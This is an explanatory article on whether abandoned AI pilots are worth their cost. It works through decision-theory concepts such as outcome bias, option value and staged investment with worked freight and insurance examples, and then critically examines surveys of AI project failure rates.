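# Failing fast with AI: when abandoned experiments are worth what they cost

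## What does it mean to say that a failed AI project was worth running?

Failing fast is the business practice of testing a new product or project early and cheaply, and stopping as soon as the results look poor. Companies now apply it to artificial intelligence, trying many tools and dropping a good share of them. Defenders hold that a dropped project can still have been a sensible thing to try, while critics reply that "failing fast" is often a euphemism for waste. Each side is right about some projects, and a few ideas from economics and decision theory help to tell which.

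Suppose a freight company pays $20,000 for a three-week trial of an AI tool that reads customers' emails and drafts price quotes. Two clerks check every draft before it goes out. They find a wrong fuel surcharge in about one quote in five, and correcting the drafts takes longer than writing quotes from scratch. The company drops the tool, which would have cost $400,000 to roll out to all twelve offices. Did the company waste its $20,000?

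The story so far isn't enough to tell whether the trial was worth running. A reader would also need to know three things that were fixed before the first email came in: what odds the managers gave the tool, what they would have done without a trial, and whether they would really have gone ahead if the clerks had liked it.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision analysts judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew at the time, not by its outcome, because a sound decision can turn out badly and a reckless one can succeed. Most people accept this principle when they hear it but then fail to apply it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked twenty undergraduates to rate the thinking behind a set of medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass on a 55-year-old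 man, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Eight of them were asked afterwards whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, found the same effect.

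The bias also affects how people judge a decision to turn down a risk. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students rated a man's choice to take a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. They rated the choice lower when they learned that the gamble would have won. A company that turns down an AI tool can expect to be judged the same way if a rival then prospers with it.

A project's outcome can still be evidence about whether the decision to run it was sound. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know the odds a decision-maker faced can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign that the odds were bad, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide them. An executive reviewing a failed AI project is often in this position, because most of what she knows about the case for it comes from the people who proposed it. She can learn little about the managers from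 one failed trial, but if they have approved fifteen at "about even odds" and all fifteen have failed, she should stop believing their odds. Managers can help by writing down their expectations before a trial starts, so that a reviewer has something other than the result to go on.

### The basic terms

A *pilot* is a limited trial of an AI system in real work, which an organisation runs before deciding whether to use the system at full scale. The freight company's three weeks were a pilot. The *scale-up decision* is the later choice between paying for full deployment and stopping. A *lemon* is a project that the organisation, after seeing the results, judges not worth continuing. This usage is unrelated to the economist George Akerlof's point about markets where sellers know more than buyers.

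By the time of the scale-up decision, the $20,000 is a *sunk cost*, money the company has spent and cannot recover, so it should not affect the decision. But managers often keep paying for a doomed project because stopping would mean admitting an expensive mistake. One of the older reasons for failing fast is that a small mistake is easier to admit.

*Option value* is the value of being able to decide later, after learning more, whether to go ahead. The freight company ran a pilot first and so kept an *abandonment option*, the right to stop after one stage and avoid the cost of the next. It would have given up that right if it had signed a three-year contract for all twelve offices on the first day.

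The *value of information* is the expected gain from a test result, and it comes only from the decisions that the result can change. Howard (1973), in *The Theory and Application of Decision Analysis*, put this in terms of flexibility, saying that nobody can state what knowledge is worth without stating which decisions they are free to adjust once they have it. Managers who had already signed for all twelve offices could have learned just as much about the surcharges, but the knowledge would have been worthless for that purchase.

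People readily approve of tests that cannot change a decision. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of cancer, who had agreed with her physician to start treatment immediately only if the chance was 20% or more. The available X-ray detected 80% of cancers and gave a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. Out of 1,000 such women, 50 have cancer and 40 of them test positive, along with 190 of the 950 who are healthy. A positive result therefore means a chance of 40 in 230, or about 17%, which is still below the threshold. No result could justify treatment, and the X-ray had its own costs and dangers. Yet on a scale from −30 to 30, students gave the decision to test average ratings of 11.2 and 16.8, depending on whether the woman turned out to have cancer, and gave the decision not to test −9.3 and −1.0. Testing feels responsible, and managers who approve AI pilots probably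 share that feeling.

### The argument for a failed pilot

With these terms in hand, the argument is short. A pilot that ended as a lemon was still a good decision if, before it began, four things were true:

1. The test was cheap compared with the commitment it came before.
2. Its result could change the next decision.
3. The loss was bounded, so that a bad trial could not cost much more than its price.
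4. Somebody would act on the result.

By a strict standard, a test is cheap only if it costs less than the expected improvement in the later decision. A project that would be a bad investment if funded all at once can therefore become a good one when the investor pays in stages. Beyond the expense, there is also the stigma of failure. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) note in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that it can deter people from tests that are well worth their direct price.

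Besides producing a result that could matter, a trial needs somebody who will act on that result. A trial may clearly answer a question that matters and still change nothing, because the person who receives the answer has no budget or because the project's sponsor also judges its results. Kerr and colleagues set the same condition for experiments in new companies, where an investor has to be able to use the finding when deciding whether to put in more money.

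The freight company does well on cost, since it paid 5% of the price of the roll-out, and on bounded loss, since the clerks stopped wrong quotes from reaching customers. Whether it meets the other two conditions depends on its managers. If the finance director had already ruled out spending $400,000 on software in any foreseeable year, the trial could not have led to a roll-out, and the company would have wasted its money even if the tool had drafted every quote perfectly.

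### What a dropped project may leave behind

Saying that a project was worth running is a judgement about the decision to run it. Whether it left something useful behind is a separate question about the outcome, and a project can succeed on one count and fail on the other. An organisation may be left with three main things after it drops a project.

One possible benefit of a failed project is that it avoided a larger loss. Such savings get more credit than they deserve, because they are real only if the organisation would otherwise have gone ahead. The pilot spared the freight managers most of $400,000 if they were about to sign for all twelve offices, but saved them nothing if they would never have bought the tool untested. In that case they paid for a chance that the tool would work, which can still have been a good bet even though it didn't. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing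 Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, use a similar bet as their central example: a startup that an investor would refuse as a single all-or-nothing investment but should be willing to test. The test goes badly nine times in ten and the investor loses what it cost, but the gain from the tenth case covers those losses.

Another is *transferable learning*, meaning whatever a pilot teaches or builds that stays useful when the model, vendor or project changes. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how firms adopt AI while the technology is improving quickly, attributes nearly all of a pilot's value to this learning. In the model, a pilot is worth the expected increase in the value of the later deployment decision, regardless of how many people use it or how good the prototype looks. A polished demonstration that leaves no reusable capability can justify very little spending, while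 a pilot with modest results can justify much more if the firm learns how to map the workflow, evaluate failures, arrange access to its data and connect a model that it can later replace.

The last is a chance to try again. The *frontier*, meaning the capability, reliability and price of the best AI models available at a given date, keeps moving, so a tool that fails this spring may pass next spring. The company can then run a *retest*, which repeats the dropped project's trial with a newer model. The value of this chance depends on why the project failed. A better model may well fix the problem if the tool misread a surcharge table it had been given, but it will still get the surcharges wrong if the rules exist only in the heads of two senior clerks. A company that records only "did not work" loses most of this value because it can't tell which projects to retest.

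"We learned something" can refer to any of these, which is part of why it is so hard to dispute. A manager who made a good bet and lost does not need the phrase, because she can show what the odds and stakes were. A few useful notes at the end do not justify a trial that nobody had reason to run.

### Where "fail fast" comes from

Engineers use the term "fail fast" for a system that stops and reports an error at once instead of continuing with a possibly faulty process. In management, Sim Sitkin of Duke University was writing about the value of small failures by 1992, and in a 2001 Stanford speech Carol Bartz, who ran the software company Autodesk, described her approach as "fail-fast forward". Rita McGrath of Columbia Business School developed the idea further in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011, and one of her principles was to contain the downside. Her example was Kao, a Japanese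 chemicals firm that was considering making floppy disks but did not know whether anyone would accept them from a company not known for technology. To find out without building a factory, Kao bought another manufacturer's disks and put its own brand on them.

Venture capitalists had already used the same logic in their contracts. They pay a startup in rounds and secure the right to replace the managers or abandon the company between rounds, a practice that, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf recount, economists have documented since William Sahlman (1990) and Paul Gompers (1995). They need that right because they are poor at predicting which startups will succeed. At one large and successful venture firm, Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores partners gave startups when they first invested and the eventual returns. Across American startups that first received venture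 capital between 1985 and 2009, about 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the gross return. These are *long shots*, projects with a small chance of a large payoff. For an investor who holds many of them, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf write, failure "is not necessarily bad if the best projects are being selected".

The Lean Startup method, which Steve Blank advocated and Eric Ries popularised in 2011, combined the two traditions. A founder builds a "minimum viable product", a bare version that tests as many assumptions as possible before the founder spends heavily. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) describes a similar shift among investors towards a "spray and pray" style, in which they give a little money and limited oversight to more startups, each of which they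 are more likely to abandon.

Large companies have since carried the habit over to AI. Okta, which sells digital-identity software, released around 120 AI pilots and features in two years and scrapped half, according to Briefly's *Corporate America is taking a lesson from Silicon Valley*. Ordinary companies can abandon projects as venture capitalists do, but they mostly can't expect the enormous payoff that makes a high failure rate tolerable. A fund can write off most of its startups because one success like Google pays for all of them, whereas a tool that drafts freight quotes will never earn that much.

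### The complaint that it excuses poor planning

Critics of failing fast mostly accept that tests are useful, but they object to the slogan's effect on the people who repeat it. Tulsidas (2024), in *‘Fail fast’ has become the de facto business success formula*, describes using the method for years on dozens of projects before giving it up. He found that it created a false sense of progress, and that people who expected to fail treated the first obstacle as a failure and moved on too soon. He adds that the advice suits those with money to spare, since most entrepreneurs cannot afford to fail even once.

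Others have made the charge about AI in particular. Briefly's *Failing fast is a lot harder than it sounds* describes executives who use the language of failing fast to present large AI investments as learning rather than waste, while their companies still struggle to define failure or decide when to end a project. INSEAD Knowledge's *Trap behind AI experimentation* says leaders are repeating a mistake from the digital-transformation boom of a decade ago, when executives let experiments run unchecked in the hope that a few would succeed, and ended up with scattered projects that drained time, talent and money. Fortune's *Getting past the pilot* (2026) reports that business leaders at a round table in June 2026 gave a similar account, in which stalled pilots are often more the fault of planning, processes and expectations than of the technology. Sean Bruich, Amgen's chief technology officer,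 was happy to see a great many ideas, as long as the company keeps "very tight governance" over which pilots it approves.

Most of this is compatible with the argument for cheap tests. A company that cannot define failure has no result to act on, and a founder who would lose her house does not face a bounded loss, so each case fails one of the four conditions and the argument does not support running the trial. Tulsidas's point about giving up too soon is harder to reconcile with the argument, because the four conditions as they stand do not prevent a *false negative*, a test result that indicates a project does not work when it would have worked. Three weeks may have been too short for the freight company's clerks to learn how to give the tool the surcharge table. If so, the company ran a cheap test with a bounded loss and acted promptly on the result, but abandoned a tool it should have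 kept.

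## What is a cheap test worth if you can stop after it?

A test can be worth several times its price even if it sometimes rejects a good project, as long as the company stops when the result is bad. The test's value depends on a few numbers. Venture capital is the simplest case, because the test is a first round of funding.

### An investment in two stages

Ewens and colleagues describe an investor who can fund a startup in two rounds. The first round costs X and ends with news about the business, such as whether the prototype works or early customers like it. The news is good with probability p1. The investor then decides whether to pay Y for the second round, which succeeds with probability pS if the news was good. Success pays V and failure pays nothing.

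The way to value the first round is to work backwards. After good news, the second round has an expected payoff of pS × V and costs Y, so the chance to make that investment is worth pS × V − Y. The investor gets that chance only with probability p1, but pays X in every case. The first round is therefore worth funding if

p1 × (pS × V − Y) > X

Staging helps because the investor pays Y only after good news, which is why Y is inside the brackets in this formula.

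In their example, the first round costs $4 million, the second costs $10 million and a successful company is worth $100 million. The chance of good news is 20%, and the chance of success after good news is 40%. After good news, the second round is worth $40 million on average, or $30 million after subtracting its cost. A 20% chance of $30 million is worth $6 million, which leaves the investor $2 million ahead on average after paying for the first round.

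Yet 92% of such projects fail. Out of 100 of them, 80 end after the first round and lose $4 million each, and another 12 fail after the second and lose $14 million each. The remaining eight make $86 million each. The failures lose $488 million in total and the successes make $688 million.

If the investor had to commit the whole $14 million at the start, and a bad first result meant certain failure, the project would still have an 8% chance of paying $100 million. Its expected payoff would be $8 million, so it would lose $6 million on average. The abandonment option accounts for the whole $8 million difference between the two versions, because it gives the investor an 80% chance of saving $10 million. An investor who stages the money but never stops after a bad result also loses $6 million on average.

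The right to stop is worth less if a bad first result doesn't rule out success. If the startup still had a 5% chance of success after bad news, committing everything at the start would lose $2 million instead of $6 million, and the right to stop would be worth $4 million. At 10%, the second round would be worth exactly what it costs, so the right to stop would be worth nothing. Above 10%, the investor would fund the second round whatever the first result, and Ewens and colleagues note that the first-stage experiment is then "not relevant".

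The formula also gives the lowest chance of good news that an investor should accept. With these costs and payoffs, it is 4 in 30, or about 13%. A cheaper first round lowers that minimum, and Ewens and colleagues find signs that after cloud computing made startups cheaper to launch, investors backed ones that were less likely to succeed.

A test can meet this standard without being cheap in the everyday sense. Kerr and colleagues imagine a project that costs $110 to bring to market and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so funding it without a test loses $10 on average. A test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $1,000 minus the $110 cost, or $890. A 10% chance of $890 is worth $89, so an investor could reasonably spend up to $89 to test a $110 project. The freight company's trial cost only 5% of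 its roll-out, but whether that was a good price also depends on the odds and the payoff.

### A pilot that is sometimes wrong

In these examples the investor loses nothing by stopping after a bad result. A bad result from an AI pilot is less reliable, because the pilot might run during an unusually hard month or end before staff have learned to use the system.

Suppose an insurer is considering an AI system that sorts incoming claims. Its managers think the system has a 20% chance of working. It would bring in £2 million if it worked and nothing if it didn't, and the roll-out costs £500,000 either way. A pilot costs £20,000.

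Rolling out the system untested would cost £500,000 and return £400,000 on average, a loss of £100,000. Without a pilot, sensible managers would do nothing, so a pilot is worth running only if its average gain is above zero.

A perfect pilot would lead to a roll-out one time in five, and each roll-out would gain £1.5 million. The pilot would therefore be worth £300,000 on average, or £280,000 after subtracting its £20,000 cost. Decision analysts call the £300,000 the expected value of perfect information. As *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains, it is an upper limit on the expected gain from any new information. The insurer's managers can calculate it before anyone designs a pilot. They should refuse a pilot priced at £350,000, however good the design, unless they expect to gain something from it besides learning whether to roll out this system.

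A more realistic pilot might be right 80% of the time, both for systems that would work and for systems that wouldn't. If the insurer ran 100 such pilots, the results would look like this on average:

| | Passes the pilot | Fails the pilot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would work | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Would not work | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The insurer abandons 68 of its 100 projects and rolls out 32, half of which turn out to be useless. The pilots cost £2 million and the roll-outs £16 million, while the 16 working systems bring in £32 million. The profit is £14 million, or £140,000 per pilot, although only 16% of the projects produce anything.

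Four of the 68 abandoned projects, or about 6%, are false negatives, and they make up a fifth of all the systems that would have worked. Each would have gained the insurer £1.5 million, so the insurer missed out on £6 million in profit, three times the cost of running all 100 pilots. It might recover some of this by testing the same systems again later.

A more lenient pilot would fail fewer good systems but pass more bad ones, and the 16 useless roll-outs already waste £8 million. In this example, passing one more percentage point of the good systems is worth £3,000 per pilot, while passing one more percentage point of the bad ones costs £4,000, so a one-for-one trade would lose money. It would become worthwhile if a working system brought in £3 million instead of £2 million. Tulsidas's complaint that people give up too soon is therefore strongest where successes are very valuable and failed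 roll-outs are cheap.

These results also depend on the managers' 20% estimate being about right. If the true chance were 5%, more than four in five of the systems that passed would be useless. Managers who still believed the chance was 20% would roll them out anyway, and a pilot that would have been a good investment at 20% would lose the insurer an average of £55,000, even with the same accuracy and price.

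### When no result would change the decision

Suppose next that the pilot is no better than a coin flip. Half of all systems pass, but a system that passes still has only a 20% chance of working, so the managers should ignore the result, and the £20,000 they spent on the pilot is wasted. If they trust the result, half the time they will go ahead with a roll-out that loses £100,000 on average, which raises the expected loss to £70,000 per pilot, including the cost of the pilot itself.

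A roll-out that costs £500,000 and might pay £2 million needs at least a 25% chance of success. The pilot has information value only if some result could move the managers' estimate across that threshold. If they start at 20%, a pass can raise their estimate above 25% only if the pilot is right more than about 57% of the time, and the pilot covers its cost only if it is right at least 60% of the time. Each percentage point of accuracy above 60% adds £7,000. A vendor's demonstration on hand-picked claims could easily fall short, because a useless system would probably pass it too.

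The managers' starting beliefs matter in the same way. Managers have no reason to prefer either choice when the chance of success is 25%. With the pilot that is right 80% of the time, managers who start at 5% should raise their estimate to only 17% after a pass, by the same arithmetic as Baron and Hershey's X-ray, so they should not roll the system out whatever the result. Managers who start at 60% should still put the chance at 27% after a fail, so they should roll it out either way. The pilot can change a sensible decision only if the starting chance is between about 8% and 57%, and it is worth most at exactly 25%.

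Outside this range, a pilot cannot change the decision, however little it costs. A £200 pilot wastes £200, and a free one still takes up people's time. Confident managers are therefore sometimes right to skip the pilot. If they run one anyway to learn something for other projects, they should say what they expect to learn and which later project would use it.

### Why more uncertainty can make a test more valuable

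Uncertainty can be a reason to test an investment, though it is usually a reason to avoid one. The table below shows five versions of the insurer's project that differ only in how widely the possible payoffs are spread. Each has an average payoff of £400,000 and would lose £100,000 on average if the insurer rolled it out untested.

| Chance that it works | Payoff if it works | Value of a perfect test, before its price |
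|---|---|---|
| 80% | £500,000 | £0 |
| 50% | £800,000 | £150,000 |
| 20% | £2 million | £300,000 |
| 10% | £4 million | £350,000 |
| 1% | £40 million | £395,000 |

With a perfect test, the insurer collects the same average payoff in every row but pays for the roll-out only when the system works. It pays £500,000 half the time in the 50% version and almost never in the 1% version. More generally, a company that can stop after the test benefits from a wider spread of outcomes, because the good outcomes are better and it still never loses more than the price of the test. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* similarly proves that uncertainty about future AI models raises the value of running a pilot or waiting but does not change the value of deploying immediately.

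The last row deserves some scepticism. Hardly any manager can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and at 0.1% the same test would be worth less than £40,000. The test would also have to be extremely accurate. If it were right only 80% of the time, then even at 1%, about 96% of the systems that passed would be useless.

The logic holds up better in oil exploration. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, point out that a seismic test is cheap compared with a rig and removes much of the uncertainty about a field. An oil company may be right to pay for the test even if it expects to lose money by drilling, because it can stop after a poor result. They also derive a rule for projects that a company reviews continuously and can stop at any moment. Under their assumptions, continuing can make sense even when the expected benefit is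 negative, if the standard deviation of the benefit (a measure of its spread) is more than about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing.

All of this requires the company to learn the answer before it commits. Huchzermeier and Loch (2001), in *Project Management Under Risk*, studied research projects that managers can correct midway as well as abandon. Santiago and Vakili (2004), in *Value of Flexibility in Managing R&D Projects Revisited*, used the same model to ask whether more uncertainty makes that flexibility more valuable. They found that a wider spread of market payoffs raises either the value of the whole project or the value of the flexibility. They found no general rule for uncertainty about technical development or about how good a product the market will demand. In their model, the firm learns what the market demands only after launch, when it can no longer stop. In one example,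 a project is worth 236 when the firm can predict this almost exactly, but 204 and then 190 as it becomes harder to predict. Flexibility is worth nothing in the first case and only about 13 in the other two, too little to make up for the loss.

The insurer would be in the same position if it were mainly worried about how a regulator will treat automated claims decisions in two years. It can't find that out from a month-long pilot, so the uncertainty makes the roll-out riskier without making the pilot more valuable.

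Sometimes a company can also get its answer for free by waiting. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, distinguish uncertainty that makes firms delay an investment from uncertainty that the investment helps to resolve. They suggest this difference could explain why research spending holds up better in recessions than spending on equipment and buildings. The insurer faces both kinds. It can learn next year's model prices by waiting, but it has to try an AI system on its own claims files to find out whether they are too messy for one.

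### Why the riskier option can come first

So far the insurer has had one system to consider. Companies often have several candidates for the same job but will adopt only one, so they have to decide which to test first. Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*.

In his example, a firm wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 55 or 100, with equal odds. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The firm should develop omega first, even though alpha costs less, saves more on average (77.5 against 48) and always saves something.

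Weitzman's calculation includes interest and development time, but *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) uses a simpler version without them. A firm that starts with alpha always pays for omega too, because a 20% chance of 240 is worth another 20 whether alpha saves 55 or 100. A firm that starts with omega has a 20% chance of finding the 240 and stopping without paying for alpha. Its average net gain is 78, compared with 75 for the firm that starts with alpha. The difference of 3 is the average saving from a 20% chance of avoiding alpha's cost of 15.

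The advantage of testing omega first is small. It is even smaller in Weitzman's original version, where omega also takes twice as long to develop and the two orders are worth 56.3 and 55.9. In the simpler version, a firm that developed alpha and never tested omega would gain only 62.5, so ignoring the risky option loses much more than testing it second.

Weitzman's general rule gives every option a score, which he calls its reservation price. The score is the reward a firm would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between stopping with it and paying to test the option. For an option that either succeeds or fails, divide the cost of the test by the chance of success and subtract the result from the payoff. Omega's score is 240 − 20/0.2, or 140, while alpha's is 70. The firm tests the option with the highest score first and stops once its best result so far beats the score of every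 untested option.

A firm that finds a dud can move on to the next option, so how bad an option's worst outcome might be doesn't affect its place in the order. This is why the rule favours long shots. If two options have the same expected net gain, the firm should start with the one that is less likely to succeed, since its payoff must be larger. But risk alone is not a reason to test an option first. If every option would pay the same if it worked, the firm should start with the one with the highest chance of success per pound spent on testing. An insurer comparing two claims systems that would save the same amount has no reason to begin with the less proven one.

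The rule also assumes that the firm knows the odds and that testing one option teaches it nothing about the others. The second assumption is doubtful for AI products, because many of them run on the same few models. If one claims system fails because its model can't read handwritten forms, the insurer should expect less of every other system that uses that model. Weitzman listed this kind of learning among his omissions, along with risk aversion and the chance to quit halfway through a test, and he recommended his scores only as a rough guide for planning. Later work has filled some of these gaps. Beyhaghi and Cai report that a form of the rule still works when a test has several stages and the firm can stop between them. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) notes that little is known about the general case in which the options' rewards are correlated.

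Weitzman also assumes that a firm has to test an option before adopting it, but software buyers don't have to. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that the best order and the best time to stop may both change when a firm can take an option untested. Suppose alpha were a finished product and the 15 were only the price of a trial. Once omega has failed, the firm will adopt alpha whether it saves 55 or 100, so the trial cannot change the decision. The firm should test omega and, if that fails, buy alpha without a trial, which raises its average gain from 78 to 90.

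## Do high failure rates show that AI pilots are a waste?

In the insurer's example, a company drops 68 of its 100 AI projects and still makes £14 million. Surveys of real companies report similar or higher failure rates. These rates don't prove that AI pilots waste money, though news stories often treat them as proof. Several of the surveys counted something other than failed pilots, and even an accurate failure rate leaves out what the failures cost and what the successes earned.

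### What the surveys counted

The most famous figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It was produced by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which develops a framework for connecting AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Another common figure comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which reported that 42% of companies were abandoning most of their AI projects before regular use in real work, up from 17% a year earlier.

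Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that 25% of business leaders worked at organisations that had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production. In November, SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) attributed the abandoned projects to unclear business value. McKinsey's annual survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 37% of respondents credited AI with some effect on their organisation's operating profit.

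| Survey | Who answered | When | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT NANDA | People at 52 organisations, plus 153 leaders at conferences | Published July 2025 | Organisations with a task-specific AI tool in production (5%) |
| S&P Global | 1,006 managers and professionals | October–November 2024 | Companies that drop most AI projects before production (42%) |
| Deloitte | 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries | August–September 2025 | Respondents whose organisations had deployed at least 40% of their experiments (25%) |
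| SnapLogic | Enterprises | Published November 2026 | Enterprises that had abandoned agentic AI projects (54%) |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels | May–June 2026 | Respondents who saw any effect on operating profit (37%) |

The 95% figure has the weakest support. According to MIT NANDA, 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. So about one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The 95% also includes the 80% of organisations that never ran one. The researchers counted a tool as a success if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit, so the figure doesn't measure profit itself. They call their numbers only "directionally accurate".

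The sample was also small and mixed. PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail as learning gap widens* describes interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 leaders at four industry conferences and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. Large companies in the study took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so some apparent failures may have been unfinished pilots. In the same report, about 67% of tools built with outside partners and 33% of those built in-house reached deployment, which is hard to reconcile with a 5% success rate. About 83% of pilots of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT led to adoption.

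Journalists have also misread the Deloitte figure. The headline of The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) presents a share of respondents as a share of pilots. Deloitte found that 25% of respondents had deployed at least 40% of their experiments, which is compatible with a wide range of success rates. The average would be 10% if those organisations had deployed exactly 40% and the rest none, but almost 55% if they had deployed everything and the rest just under 40%. Many respondents also seem to have regarded their pilots as unfinished, because 54% expected to reach the 40% mark within six months. However, Deloitte surveyed only organisations that already had an AI system in daily use, which leaves out companies where every project had failed.

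### Why a failure rate can rise as companies do more

S&P Global asked people to estimate what percentage of their organisation's AI projects were abandoned between proof of concept (an early trial of whether an idea can work) and production. The average answer was 46%, so slightly more than half survived. The survey took place in late 2024, so it describes projects that used the models of 2023 and 2024, although people often quote the figure as being for 2025.

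Companies put much more AI into use in the same year that the share abandoning most of their AI projects jumped from 17% to 42%. Among organisations investing in AI, the share with generative AI in production rose from 41% to 60%. A company that tries ten projects and drops three keeps seven. If it tries thirty the next year and drops eighteen, it keeps twelve, even though its failure rate has doubled to 60% and it now counts among the companies that abandon most of their projects.

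Still, although most companies in the survey thought AI was helping them, the extra projects had not made them happier with the results. In a shorter summary, S&P Global (2025) noted that the share of organisations reporting a positive effect fell from 81% to 76% for revenue growth and from 79% to 74% for cost management. Almost half of those using generative AI had seen no strong benefit for any of their main objectives.

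Surveys that ask whether a company has ever abandoned a project are even harder to interpret, because the answer depends on how many it has tried. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of being dropped and every company runs eight. About 57% of companies will then drop at least one, even though 90% of all projects survive. SnapLogic's 54% could therefore describe companies that keep most of their AI agents, or companies that keep none. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, made the result sound broader by omitting the word "agentic" and referring to abandoned "AI projects" in the headline.

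Reported failure rates can vary widely depending on what a survey counts as failure. In Transcend's *The hidden force behind every stalled AI initiative*, 81% of enterprises had delayed, scaled back or abandoned at least one AI project in the past year. ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026) reports a CambrianEdge.ai survey in which only 18% had rolled back or abandoned their AI initiatives. Only the first figure includes delayed projects.

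### Profit is a different test

The McKinsey survey's profit results cover whole organisations, so they may not reflect individual pilots that paid off. If the freight company's tool had worked and brought in $600,000 a year, that would be only 0.1% of profit at a company with an operating profit of $600 million. A manager there might reasonably say that AI had no effect on profit. Some gains do appear within individual business functions. Where organisations used AI in supply-chain management, 41% of respondents reported lower costs there, though most of these put the saving at 10% or less.

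But the same survey's profit figures support the critics' case better than the abandonment figures do. The share of organisations using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44% in a year, while the share reporting any effect on profit stayed flat. Only about 6% said that AI accounted for at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant. This may be because new systems take more than a year to pay back their costs, but that explanation will become much harder to believe if the share reporting an effect on profit stays flat for several years while deployment keeps growing.

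A stricter test gives an even lower number. Only 3% of organisations told the research firm Gartner that AI had met their targets for output and cost-cutting, according to *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026). That result depends on how ambitious the targets were. A company that aimed to cut costs by 30% and managed 15% missed its target but may still have made a good investment.

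ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) comes closer to a success rate for individual projects. In its study, 31% of the AI uses that companies had prioritised were in full production, twice the share in 2024, and one in four initiatives was achieving the expected return on growth. Together with S&P Global's estimate and MIT NANDA's one in four, this suggests that between a quarter and a half of serious AI trials reach production. The range is rough because the three reports define both trials and production differently.

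Nearly all of these publishers also have something to sell. Deloitte, McKinsey and ISG advise companies on technology, and Gartner and S&P Global sell research. SnapLogic sells software that connects a company's systems and data. Transcend blames stalled projects on data permissions and sells tools for managing them. MIT NANDA concludes that companies need agents that learn, and lists its own framework among the technologies that will provide them. The chip maker AMD hosts a reprint of S&P Global's *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (2025). This doesn't mean that the numbers are wrong, but a high failure rate helps companies that sell a remedy to advertise it.

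### How many successes does a portfolio need?

Suppose the worst figure is right and only 5% of pilots succeed. A company that runs 100 pilots pays for 100 and gets five successes, so each success has to cover the cost of twenty pilots. More generally, a portfolio of pilots breaks even when

gain from each success = cost of one pilot ÷ share of pilots that succeed

The gain here is what remains after the company pays to roll out and run the successful system. Leaving out those costs can easily make a bad portfolio look good. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs were already limiting their use of AI.

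The table below assumes that each success gains $600,000 after these costs, and that the company stops every failed project at the end of its pilot.

| Share of pilots that succeed | Gain needed per success | Result of 100 pilots at $20,000 each | At $50,000 each | At $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 times the cost of a pilot | −$0.8 million | −$3.8 million | −$18.8 million |
| 5% | 20 times | +$1 million | −$2 million | −$17 million |
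| 10% | 10 times | +$4 million | +$1 million | −$14 million |
| 25% | 4 times | +$13 million | +$10 million | −$5 million |

A company whose pilots fail 95% of the time makes money if each costs $20,000, while one whose pilots fail 75% of the time loses money if each costs $200,000. Advice to cut back on scattered pilots therefore has to start with their cost.

MIT NANDA's report describes the 5% as producing millions of dollars in value, which can be read as good news. If each of these pilots were worth just $1 million after all costs, the average across all pilots would be $50,000, and a company that spent less than that per pilot would come out ahead on average. One of the few prices in the report is the $50,000 a law firm paid for a contract-analysis tool, though one of its lawyers kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting.

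The calculation is less favourable if some projects pass their pilots and then fail after the roll-out, which Fortune calls an "increasingly common tale" in large companies. The portfolio with a 5% success rate and $20,000 pilots, for example, makes $1 million. If five more of its projects pass their pilots, cost $400,000 each to roll out and prove useless, the company loses $2 million on them and ends up $1 million behind. Its pilots still succeed 5% of the time, and a survey of abandoned pilots would not count the failed roll-outs that caused the loss.

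Luck matters too, especially for small companies. With a 5% success rate, a company that runs 100 pilots has less than a 1% chance of having no successes, but one that runs 20 has a 36% chance. These odds assume that the pilots succeed or fail independently. If the pilots share an AI model, a long run of failures is more likely. A small company therefore has good reason to be wary of copying a large one, even if both face the same average return.

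### Okta and Johnson & Johnson

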